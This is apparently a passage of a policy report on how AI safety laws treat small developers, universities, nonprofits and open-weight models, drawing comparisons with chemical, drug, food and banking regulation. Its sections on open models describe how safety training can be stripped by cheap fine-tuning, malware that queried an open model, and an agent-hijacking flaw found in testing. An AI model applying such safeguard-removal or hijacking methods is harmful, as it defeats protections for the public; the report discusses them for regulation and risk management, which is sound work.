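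Drug law has the same division. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must show that the drug is safe and provide substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies that it works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes accepts less extensive evidence for rare or life-threatening diseases, whatever the company's size. A company with fewer than 500 employees can ask the FDA to waive the fee for its first application, which was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026 for a drug with clinical data. An FDA office also gives small companies free advice and training.

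The waiver covers only a small part of the burden, since the trials often cost tens of millions of dollars. Small companies still develop a large share of new drugs by raising money from investors or selling promising drugs to larger firms. This is some evidence that strict safety rules don't necessarily eliminate startups. However, a successful drug can earn billions of dollars under patent, while an AI startup can't count on years of protection from competitors.

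### Small farms and food producers

US food law is more generous to small producers. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 exempts a farm from most of the federal produce safety standards if its food sales average less than $500,000 a year and most of those sales go directly to consumers or to nearby restaurants and shops. Farms with no more than $25,000 in annual produce sales are exempt from the standards altogether. Both thresholds are adjusted for inflation. Food processors with less than about $1 million in sales have simpler duties in place of a full hazard plan.

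An exempt farm, which sells less than $500,000, must still show customers its name and address, and it still may not sell contaminated food. The FDA can withdraw the exemption if investigators link the farm to an outbreak.

Sales are a reasonable measure here because they roughly track how many people eat the food. The limit on where the food can be sold also helps, since investigators can trace an outbreak more easily when the buyers are local. A family farm that sells widely can still cause serious harm. In 2011, cantaloupes from Jensen Farms in Colorado caused a listeria outbreak that killed 33 people in several states. The farm probably would not have qualified for the exemption, because it supplied distributors across much of the country.

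### Silicon Valley Bank

Banking law sorts firms by assets. Every insured US bank must meet capital requirements and undergo regular examinations, and larger banks have further duties, such as stress tests that estimate their losses in a recession. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress applied tougher standards to banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the general threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply the standards to groups above $100 billion where it saw a need. The Fed's 2019 rules gave most groups between $100 billion and $250 billion much lighter requirements than those for the largest banks.

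Silicon Valley Bank's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. The bank put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9 and had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. The government protected all deposits, including those above the insurance limit, because it feared the panic would spread.

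The Federal Reserve's own review, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr and published that April, mainly blamed the bank's managers and directors for failing to manage basic risks. It also found that supervisors had not recognized how serious the bank's weaknesses were as it grew, and had not forced it to fix the ones they identified. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The review concluded that the lighter rules and less assertive supervision had made effective oversight harder.

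Under the earlier rules, the bank would have needed enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated that it would have been about 17 percent short of that requirement in February 2023. The bank would also have faced stress tests sooner. Under the new rules, it entered the heavier tier only in 2021, after its average assets over four quarters passed $100 billion, and its first full stress test was not due until 2024.

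The old rules might not have saved the bank. The liquidity requirement assumed withdrawals over 30 days, but the bank lost about a quarter of its deposits in one day. The Fed's 2022 stress test assumed falling interest rates, so it would have missed the main danger, which was rising rates. Supervisors could also have acted more forcefully under the rules they had. The 2018 law was therefore probably one of several causes.

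For AI laws, the most useful lesson is how long the stricter rules took to apply. A four-quarter average and a long transition gave the bank years of lighter treatment while it tripled in size. California's revenue test has a similar delay, and AI companies can grow faster than banks.

### Where the pattern holds

| Field | What triggers the main safety duties | What smaller firms get |
|---|---|---|
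| Chemicals | Amount of a listed substance | Simpler duties only if the process is less risky; very small employers may avoid planned inspections |
| Nuclear material | Type and amount of material, or type of facility | Lower annual fees |
| Drugs | Selling a new drug | A waiver of the first application fee, and free advice |
| Food | Producing food for sale | Exemption from many safety standards |
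| Banking | Taking insured deposits, with more duties as assets grow | Lighter liquidity rules and fewer stress tests |

A small chemical, nuclear or drug firm can do damage far out of proportion to its sales, so the fixed benefit of regulating it (B in Bradford's extended formula) is large. B is small for a food stall or a village bank, because a smaller business of that kind can do less damage at worst. Assets also measure a bank's danger better than revenue measures an AI developer's, since a larger bank's failure generally hurts more people.

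The inspection rule for very small employers is an exception to this pattern. Every year Congress bars OSHA from conducting planned safety inspections of employers with 10 or fewer workers in industries with below-average injury rates. OSHA still lists exempt industries for 2026. GAO found that the rule might exempt 60 of the 1,345 sites that had reported ammonium nitrate to the government by August 2013 from these inspections. In a budget request, OSHA asked Congress for permission to inspect small sites where a catastrophe could happen, arguing that neither headcount nor injury rates predict such accidents.

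The Center for Public Integrity's *Retail exemption shields some fertilizer facilities stringent safety inspections* (2013) reported that OSHA was checking whether this rule had covered West Fertilizer. It probably had not, because GAO's list of exempt industries with ammonium nitrate does not include farm-supply wholesalers, the company's category.

Drug law has had a harmful exception too. Compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines for individual patients, do not need FDA approval for each mixture. This makes sense for a local pharmacist making one prescription at a time, but by 2012 the New England Compounding Center, a Massachusetts pharmacy, was using this exception to ship thousands of vials around the country. Its contaminated steroid injections infected more than 750 people and killed more than 60. Congress responded in 2013 by creating a separate category for large-scale compounders,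 with federal inspections and manufacturing standards.

These exceptions make existing law a less reliable guide to good policy, because farmers and retailers have political influence and legislators may exempt them for reasons unrelated to risk. Still, the compounding and fertilizer cases went wrong in a similar way. Officials relied on the kind of business a firm appeared to be, but the firm had come to handle far more of the dangerous product than they expected.

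### How far the comparison carries over to AI

State AI laws exempt small frontier developers from both fees and some safety duties. New York and Illinois charge only large developers for the cost of administering the law, which resembles the fee reductions for small nuclear licensees. But New York, Illinois and California also excuse small developers from the safety framework requirement, a kind of duty that nuclear and drug regulators would not normally waive for a small company.

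Supporters of full duties can fairly cite these precedents, but chemical regulators have a much better measure of danger. A pound of chlorine is as poisonous now as it was in 1994, and toxicologists know roughly what concentration harms people. Training compute is only an uncertain proxy for capability. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that AI efficiency grows sixfold each year. If chlorine's toxicity grew that fast, EPA's 2,500-pound threshold would have to fall to about 420 pounds after one year and 12 pounds after three to give the same protection.

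Chemical thresholds also start from the amount that could hurt someone; EPA, for example, did not set its chlorine threshold near the size of the country's largest tank. American legislators, by contrast, set their AI threshold at 10^26 training operations when few, if any, models had used that many, so it mostly identifies unusually large training runs. Nobody has established how many operations it takes to train a dangerous model, and the number may differ for hacking and biology.

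Seveso III's method of adding up hazards does not work well for AI models. Two half-full chlorine tanks can leak into one cloud, but two models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations each do not become a single model trained with 10^26. A chemical inspector can also measure what is in a tank. Chlorine gas thins out with distance, whereas someone who steals a model can copy it and use it anywhere.

This uncertainty weakens the case for relying on compute alone without strengthening the case for revenue. EPA's lightest program is a better precedent for adding capability tests than for using revenue, since a site qualifies for it by analyzing its own worst case.

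US chemical law also partly covers hazards missing from the list. Under the Clean Air Act's general duty clause, anyone who handles an extremely hazardous substance must identify the dangers, take the steps needed to prevent a release, and limit the harm if one occurs. The clause applies to unlisted substances and has no minimum quantity or firm size. An AI law could similarly require any developer that has good reason to think its model is dangerous to take reasonable precautions, even if the model is below the compute threshold. Such a duty would be vague, and a developer might avoid testing its model so that it has no reason to think the model is dangerous. The duty would also give officials no list of sites to inspect. The clause was already law before the 2013 explosion at West Fertilizer, but no one used it to make the company move its ammonium nitrate out of wooden bins.

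## Exemptions for universities, nonprofits and open-source developers

West Fertilizer was exempt from OSHA's process safety rules because it counted as a retailer, not because it was small. AI laws also exempt developers based on what they are or do. New York exempts universities doing academic research, and the European Union excuses publishers of open models from some paperwork. Neither exemption has a size limit, though a university can take in billions of dollars a year and companies as large as Amazon publish model weights.

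### Universities

The original RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2025) did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. The 2026 amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), keeps the exemption only for institutions in New York State and the state's Empire AI computing consortium. They do not have to report incidents or meet any of the act's other duties for their academic research.

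Private universities outside New York lost their exemption. The act applies to any frontier model that operates in New York, so it could cover one trained at MIT. A public university in another state might still not be covered, because the act's definition of a "person" seems to leave out government bodies. These differences have no obvious safety reason.

The amendment also opened a loophole. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* describes a clause in the 2025 version that made anyone who received full rights to a frontier model a large developer. The amended text has no such clause and defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a model. A New York university could therefore train a model as academic research and sell it to a startup, which would not take on a frontier developer's duties.

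California has no broad university exemption, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) points out. Its revenue test is hard on universities because it counts tuition and hospital fees the same as AI sales. Stanford has billions of dollars in annual revenue, so it would have the full duties as soon as it began training a frontier model. Safe Superintelligence would not, even though it has far more money to spend on AI.

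The European research exclusion depends on a model's purpose, not on the type of institution that develops it. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, explains that the AI Act does not apply to models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. The act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), also excludes research models and prototypes that are not yet on the market.

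Companies can use these exclusions too. Safe Superintelligence could argue that everything it does is research. That argument would fail if it used its model in processes essential to serving customers in the EU, because the European Commission treats such use as placing the model on the market. Uploading weights to a public repository can also count as placing a model on the market, but only as part of a commercial activity, so a university that publishes a model purely for other scholars may stay outside the rules.

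### Whether universities can reach the compute lines

A university needs an exemption only if it can train a model above a legal line. Developers often estimate a training run's size with a simple formula:

Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Apertus, which Swiss public institutions released in September 2025, is one of the largest academic models with published details. Training its larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is 63 percent of Europe's compute threshold but about 6 percent of the threshold in the three state laws.

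The table shows how long different machines would need to reach each threshold. It assumes that every chip performs 10^15 operations a second at 40 percent utilization and that the machine does nothing else.

| Machine | Chips | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented university cluster | 1,000 | 10 months | 8 years |
| Alps, Switzerland, which trained Apertus | About 10,750 | 27 days | 9 months |
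| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | 12 days | 4 months |

A consortium could cross Europe's compute threshold with a few weeks on a national supercomputer. Crossing the American threshold would take four months on all of JUPITER, a supercomputer that scientists in many other fields need. Renting the chips instead would cost a university $140 million, and few research grants come close to that. New York's exemption therefore probably doesn't yet release anyone from rules they would otherwise have to follow.

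More efficient training will let universities build stronger models without crossing the compute threshold. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, a university with the leading companies' methods could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations in about a year and a half, using a run the size of Apertus's. It would have no duties under the state laws, even without an academic exemption.

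### Nonprofits

Neither California nor New York exempts nonprofit developers. The argument for exempting them is that a charity has no shareholders who gain from rushing out a model.

OpenAI's history is a good reason to doubt that nonprofits should be exempt. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, then created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board still controlled the subsidiary when OpenAI trained GPT-4. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within five days after staff and investors protested. The business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint the directors. An exemption for developers under nonprofit control would have covered OpenAI throughout and might still cover it. Exempting only the charity would not help much, because the charity could train a model and license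 it to its own subsidiary.

Independent nonprofits are much smaller. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle publishes its Olmo models with their training data. The largest Olmo 3 model, released in November 2025, took roughly 10^24 operations to train, about 1 percent of the 10^26 threshold in state law. That year the National Science Foundation and NVIDIA pledged $152 million to the institute's open models, and a single training run at the threshold would use up nearly all of it.

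The Arc Institute, a California nonprofit that studies biology, is a harder case. Training its 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 model on about 9 trillion letters of genetic code took about 2 × 10^24 operations, 20 times the threshold for biological models in President Biden's revoked executive order. The institute excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data to reduce the risk of misuse. The state laws did not require this, because they don't cover specialized biological models, whoever trains them.

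A revenue test can be harsher on nonprofits than on startups. US accounting rules generally count donations as revenue, but not the money investors pay for shares. If "gross revenues" in the state laws follows that usage, a charity that received a $600 million gift would enter the upper tier the next year, while Safe Superintelligence could raise $8 billion and remain in the lower one. A spending test would treat donated and invested money alike.

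### Open models in European and California law

The EU exempts developers of open models from writing technical documentation for regulators, preparing information for companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative if they are based elsewhere. The European Commission reasons that openness supports innovation and already provides much of the transparency that the paperwork is meant to provide. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, because a model's weights reveal little about its data.

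To qualify for the exemption, a developer must license its model so that anyone can use, modify and redistribute it. A developer therefore loses the exemption if it bans commercial use or requires a special license from companies with many users. The developer can't charge for access, but it may sell optional support and prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety.

The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says open developers must then notify regulators and take steps to ensure the model's safety and security. A developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than its training compute suggests, but the Commission will not accept the model's safeguards as a reason. This is especially sensible for open models, because anyone who downloads one can remove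 the safeguards.

California's SB 53 has no special rules for open models. In AGORA's copy of the text, a developer that publishes a model's weights must provide a transparency report, just as one that sells access must. But a developer that gives its model away may earn too little for the heavier duties to apply, so the revenue test partly exempts open models.

Incident reporting also works less well for open models. The developer must report the incidents it discovers, but it can't see what people do with downloaded copies. The rule on unauthorized access to weights doesn't help, because anyone is allowed to download published weights. If a criminal used an open model to injure ten people, the developer might have nothing to report, because the harm would fall short of the law's definition of a catastrophe.

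### The case for exempting open models

Scientists outside the leading companies need a model's weights to examine its internal workings, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that open weights allow more open research and testing. Open models also serve people whom large companies may overlook. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on phones with no signal. Open models also increase competition. Mozilla found that the best one trailed the closed leader by three points on a general index and cost 60 percent as much.

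These are good reasons to allow open models, but weaker reasons to exempt their developers from safety duties. A model that runs on a phone is far below any catastrophic-risk threshold. A developer of a much larger model can write a safety framework, test the model and still publish the weights. The exemption would lead to more open models only if the duties stopped someone from releasing one, and complying with the full duties costs little compared with a frontier training run.

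Openness does not replace the duties either. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. Outside researchers can test the finished model, but they can't learn from its weights the results of the developer's own safety tests, which a large developer's transparency report would include.

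### What open models can do

Open models are now only months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found when a publicly available closed model had first reached each leading open model's score on a general index. On December 3, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

The gap seems to be wider in hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at six to seven months in October. Earlier in the year, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

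Open and closed models already performed similarly in biology in 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

Several of the strongest open models came with weak protections. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes British and American government testing of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*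 reports that the model helped with attacks without objection, but could not complete the hardest levels of a test of turning a known flaw into a working exploit.

Most of this evidence comes from tests, but attackers do use open models. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware named LAMEHUG, which used an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba to write commands for finding and copying files. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military hacking group. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face could have cut off access, but not if the attackers had run their own copy. The attack was far from catastrophic, and a human programmer could have written the same commands.

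### Why mistakes with open models last longer

Better safeguards on an open model would help only while they remain in place. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, a malicious user can retrain the model for harmful work or delete the code that blocks such work. Even well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards, because training on ordinary data sometimes makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

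*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models have the same weakness. It cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Restricting open weights would therefore leave part of the problem in place. But a closed developer can screen customers' training examples, close suspicious accounts or shut the service down, while an open developer can do none of this once people have their own copies of the model.

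Testing before release prevents more risk for open models than for closed ones. Suppose a model has a flaw that gives attackers a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month. If a closed developer fixes the flaw after one month, the public has faced a 0.1 percent risk. If people keep using the flawed version of an open model for two years, the risk is about 2.4 percent, so finding the flaw before release would prevent about 24 times as much risk.

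The tests should also reflect what attackers can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends assessing an open model's worst-case risk by studying the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. A developer could train a copy to be as harmful as possible and test that copy before deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for resistance to tampering before its release. SB 53 would not specifically require such tests, even of a large developer.

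### Who is responsible for a modified model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the model's original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $47 million. If the modifier of a systemic-risk model can't find out or estimate its original training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, which would cost about $4.7 million.

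Someone who modifies an ordinary model enough to cross the threshold has to document only the changes, but someone who modifies a systemic-risk model that much takes on the full systemic-risk duties. The Commission explains that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones.

The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute. This threshold is a poor guide to danger, because removing safeguards takes so little compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites the UK institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove them within minutes. The Commission calls the one-third figure only indicative, and the underlying criterion is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities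 or systemic risk. It could therefore try to hold someone responsible for a modification below the threshold, but it would first have to identify them.

American law is less clear. A court would probably not treat a startup that fine-tunes a large open model with little computing power as a frontier developer, although California's counting rule, which New York copied, could cover it if read literally. Both states define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold, and the startup itself has used almost none. Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's law as also leaving out companies that only host others' models or build applications on them.

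On that reading, usually only the original developer has duties. A large developer's safety framework should arguably address tampering, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers harm that the developer's deployment materially contributes to. It's unclear whether the developer must also report an incident involving a modified copy, because the law refers to incidents with "its" frontier models.

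Legislators could cover companies that substantially increase a model's dangerous capabilities or knowingly distribute a version without safeguards, regardless of how much the modification cost. Treating everyone who modifies a model as a covered developer would be a poor solution, because it would burden thousands of harmless projects, and criminals who remove safeguards would not file transparency reports.

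### Which exemptions are harmless

Europe exempts open models from its documentation rules only below 10^25 operations, so the exemption is harmless at present if the dangerous models are all above that line. New York's university exemption is also harmless for now, since no university is known to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The state could still require universities to report incidents, which would cost them almost nothing. Europe's research exclusion is riskier, because a rich company could claim it for a powerful model that it keeps in-house.

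Blanket exemptions for nonprofits or open models could exclude a dangerous model from the rules. A nonprofit exemption could cover a leading developer, and an open-model exemption would remove safety duties from developers who cannot withdraw a dangerous model after release.

A company could use a university exemption to similar effect. Suppose a chipmaker paid a New York university $140 million to train a frontier model as academic research, and the university then published the weights. The university would be exempt, and the chipmaker would probably not count as a frontier developer because it had not trained the model. Most companies would not pay that much for a model their rivals could use for free, but a chipmaker might, since everyone who ran the model would need chips. New York could close this gap by ending the academic exemption when a university makes a frontier model available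 to outsiders.

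## Helping small developers comply instead of exempting them

If New York ended its exemption for university models shared outside the university, a research group with no safety staff could have to report incidents. Governments can keep that duty and make it easier to meet by providing advice, computing power, standard forms or testing, or by allowing more time.

Small developers differ in what they lack. Safe Superintelligence could pay for the full duties many times over, but it has only about 50 employees and cannot buy access to classified knowledge about weapons. A university group may lack both the money and the access.

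### Sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product under official supervision, usually for a few months and with some relief from the normal rules. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, announced the first one in 2015. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, counted 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021.

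The EU's AI Act requires every member country to set up an AI sandbox or share one. A developer agrees on a plan with the authority running the sandbox, tests its system for a limited time before selling it, and gets guidance and a final report that regulators must count in its favor. If the developer follows the plan and the guidance in good faith, the authorities can't fine it for breaking the act. The developer must still pay for any damage it causes, and the authority can stop the tests if there is no effective way to reduce a significant risk.

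Most of this help isn't available yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, and moved the deadline for national sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027. It also allows the AI Office, the EU's regulator for general-purpose models, to open its own sandbox with priority for small and mid-sized firms, which the European Commission planned to do in 2028. That sandbox would suit a frontier lab best, because it covers products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. But the systemic-risk duties apply to the model, not the product, and the sandbox rules don't specify whether taking part would protect a developer from a fine over its model.

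The best evidence on what sandboxes achieve comes from British finance. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, studied 56 young companies that entered the British sandbox in five groups between 2016 and 2019. They compared companies that had already entered with companies that would enter later:

Capital raised = β × (1 if the firm has entered, otherwise 0) + firm effect + quarter effect

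The firm effect removes lasting differences between companies, and the quarter effect removes ups and downs that affect them all. β measures the remaining change associated with entering. Companies raised about 15 percent more capital after entering, or $700,000 on an average deal. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1 percent. A comparison with 158 similar companies that never entered gave nearly the same results. The gains faded after about two years. They were smaller where the chief executive had a background in financial law, which suggests the regulator's guidance was part of the benefit.

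The 15 percent figure is shakier than the others. Companies raised nothing in about 94 percent of quarters, so the researchers measured capital as the logarithm of one plus the amount, and results on that scale depend on the unit of money. A 3.1-point increase in the chance of a $4.7 million deal adds about 0.48 to the average if the amounts are in dollars, but only 0.05 if they are in millions. The increase in the chance of raising money doesn't depend on the unit, and Cornelli and colleagues reached similar conclusions with methods better suited to data with many zeros. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the published version, adds that sandbox companies were more likely to survive and to patent.

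Hellmann and colleagues looked at the same sandbox and were less impressed. They separated the effect of being the kind of company that gets in from the effect of having been there:

Outcome = α + β × (ever admitted) + γ × (after entry) + controls

Admitted companies did better than similar outsiders, but no better than they had before admission. That suggests the regulator was good at picking promising companies, or that promising companies applied. With only 38 sandbox companies in the fundraising comparison, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also found that after one startup entered the sandbox, more startups appeared in the same industry and raised more money.

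Neither study measured safety. Cornelli and colleagues wrote that it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability. So the evidence shows at most that a sandbox helps young companies attract investors, which the best-funded AI labs have already done.

Sandboxes also limit the wrong part of the risk. A payments startup that tests its app on 500 customers can lose only those customers' money. Limiting a frontier model to 500 users does nothing to prevent theft of its weights or an accident during training, and a sandbox that begins shortly before sale comes too late to prevent either. Given the finding that investors seemed to treat admission as a certificate of quality, customers might also take a lab's place in an AI sandbox as proof that its model is safe.

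### Public computing power

Along with its duties for developers, SB 53 includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would preferably be part of the University of California. If the legislature funded the work, a 14-member consortium would design the cluster and report by January 1, 2027, according to the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law provides only for the design, so a later legislature would have to fund the cluster itself.

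Other governments already lend computing time. The table compares four programs with a training run of 10^26 operations, which takes about 69 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilization.

| Program | Where it stands | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| CalCompute, California | Design due January 1, 2027 | Not set by the law |
| National AI Research Resource, United States | A pilot since January 2024; the government began seeking an operator for a lasting version in 2025 | Shares of existing machines, divided among hundreds of projects |
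| AI Factories, European Union | Open to startups since 2025 | Up to 50,000 chip-hours through the fast-track route, or 0.07 percent of the run |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | Fully open since July 2025 | 5,448 chips, which would need about 17 months for the run if they did nothing else |

None of these programs would help a small company train a frontier model, and a company that has paid for 69 million chip-hours to train one doesn't need a program to supply 50,000 more for testing it. The programs are much more useful to people who study models that others have trained. At $2 an hour, 50,000 chip-hours are worth $100,000, enough for a university group to test how easily someone could remove the safeguards from several open models.

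Governments can also impose duties without a new law by setting conditions on the use of public computers. The operator of a national supercomputer could require anyone planning a run above 10^25 operations to test the model for dangerous capabilities and report the results. This condition would bind a university even in a state that exempts universities, such as New York.

### Standard forms and lighter paperwork

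A small lab writing its first safety documents may spend as much time working out what regulators want as providing it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models includes a fill-in form meant to reduce that work. According to the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, the form marks which answers are for the AI Office and which are for companies building on the model. The AI Office sees its part only if it asks, and must give a legal basis and purpose for the request. Developers of any size can use the form, so it needs no definition of a small firm. Nobody seems to have measured how many hours it saves.

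The *Safety and Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code is for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. It lets small and mid-sized signatories report in less detail and invites them to ask the AI Office for help with evaluations. It also expects developers to use independent outside evaluators. An online summary, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists two exceptions, one for models that are "similarly safe" to one that already complies and one for developers that can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The second exception keeps a startup from having to wait behind larger companies for scarce evaluators, but it also means that nobody outside the company tests the model.

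The Digital Omnibus extends much of the AI Act's relief for small firms to "small mid-caps". Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* defines these as companies that are larger than small and medium-sized firms but have fewer than 750 employees, and either turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. Reflection AI, with around 230 employees, could triple its staff and still qualify if its turnover stayed low.

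Both groups can now use a simplified form for technical documentation, and outside assessors must accept it. They can also scale their quality management systems to their size, though the European Union requires the same rigor and level of protection. ACT's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know as the AI Omnibus Enters* (2026) welcomed the changes on behalf of small technology companies, which had complained that the rules were disproportionate.

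That complaint was about the act's rules for "high-risk" systems, not frontier models, and nearly all of the relief applies to those rules. The amendments don't change the main duties of general-purpose model developers. Europe has given small firms a good deal of help, but its catastrophic-risk rules have no size exemption. A 50-person lab whose model poses systemic risk must still evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights.

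The discount on fines shows what could go wrong if legislators copied the relief into those rules. For most violations, the AI Act's maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, and since July for mid-caps, it is whichever is lower. The maximum for a mid-cap with €100 million in turnover has therefore fallen from €15 million to €3 million, which seems reasonable. But the maximum for a small company with no turnover is zero, even if it has billions in the bank. A separate article, which has no such discount, covers fines on developers of general-purpose models, so a lab with no sales can still be fined €15 million.

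### Government testing and shared warnings

Free testing by government specialists comes closest to giving a small, well-funded lab the expertise it lacks. Britain's AI Security Institute published its evaluation software, Inspect, in 2024, and any lab can run it without asking permission. The American institute that became CAISI signed agreements that year to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Combined with a known technique for hijacking agents, they could have let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

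OpenAI is also one of the companies best able to find such flaws itself. A lab with two security specialists would probably gain more from the same attention, but officials with limited staff have reason to start with the most widely used models. The Future Society estimates that testing a model trained with 10^26 operations takes about 27 months of one person's time, so a government team of 20 could test about nine such models a year. If small labs had a right to free testing, the team would need to grow or spend less time on each model.

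Some tests require knowledge that private labs can't legally obtain. For example, only people with security clearances can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon. In 2025, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration produced a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. A 50-person startup would struggle to arrange such a partnership. The government could instead run a standard set of classified tests for any frontier developer and return only a rating and advice on safeguards, without revealing the classified information.

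Developers also have unequal access to warnings about attacks. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Companies outside the group have no right to that information, and California's incident reports won't make up for it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the reports are exempt from public records requests, and that the state will send the legislature an anonymized, aggregated summary once a year from January 2027. A lab whose model has the same weakness as another company's might learn of it a year late and without the details needed to fix it.

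Sharing warnings more widely is risky because a description of how to get around a model's safeguards is also useful to attackers, who could easily steal it from a poorly secured startup. Officials could reasonably give detailed warnings only to labs that meet a basic security standard, which would also give small labs a reason to meet it.

### Pooled audits and fees

Small farms that want a safety certificate can sometimes apply as a group. The group inspects all its members, and an outside certifier checks the group's system and a sample of the farms. Checking only a sample works because one bad farm does limited damage. If five frontier labs were certified this way, the certifier might skip a lab with a dangerous model.

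Labs could still share the cost of developing audit methods. Suppose an audit costs $580,000, including $300,000 to develop methods that would suit any similar lab. If five such labs split the $300,000, each would pay $340,000 in total for a full audit. They could pay into a common fund that chose the auditor, so that no auditor depended on pleasing a client. Competing labs would have to trust the auditor not to pass one lab's secrets to another.

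Fee waivers, which help small nuclear licensees and drug companies, would do little here, because the state AI laws charge small labs no fees.

### Time to prepare

The simplest help is a delay, such as the 90 days that Illinois gives a newly large developer before its audit duty begins. In practice the company has longer to prepare. If its sales for the year pass $500 million in August, it knows then that it will become a large developer in January and need an auditor from about the start of April.

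The EU gave developers of all sizes more time to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers of new general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026. Older models have until August 2027. The Digital Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, partly because the technical standards were late. Delaying a duty makes sense when nobody can yet tell developers how to meet it, and that reason applies equally to large firms.

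A delay also reduces safety somewhat. The $4 million safety program in the earlier example prevented $8 million of expected harm a year, so going without it for 90 days would add about $2 million of expected harm, roughly what the full set of duties costs a small lab in a year.

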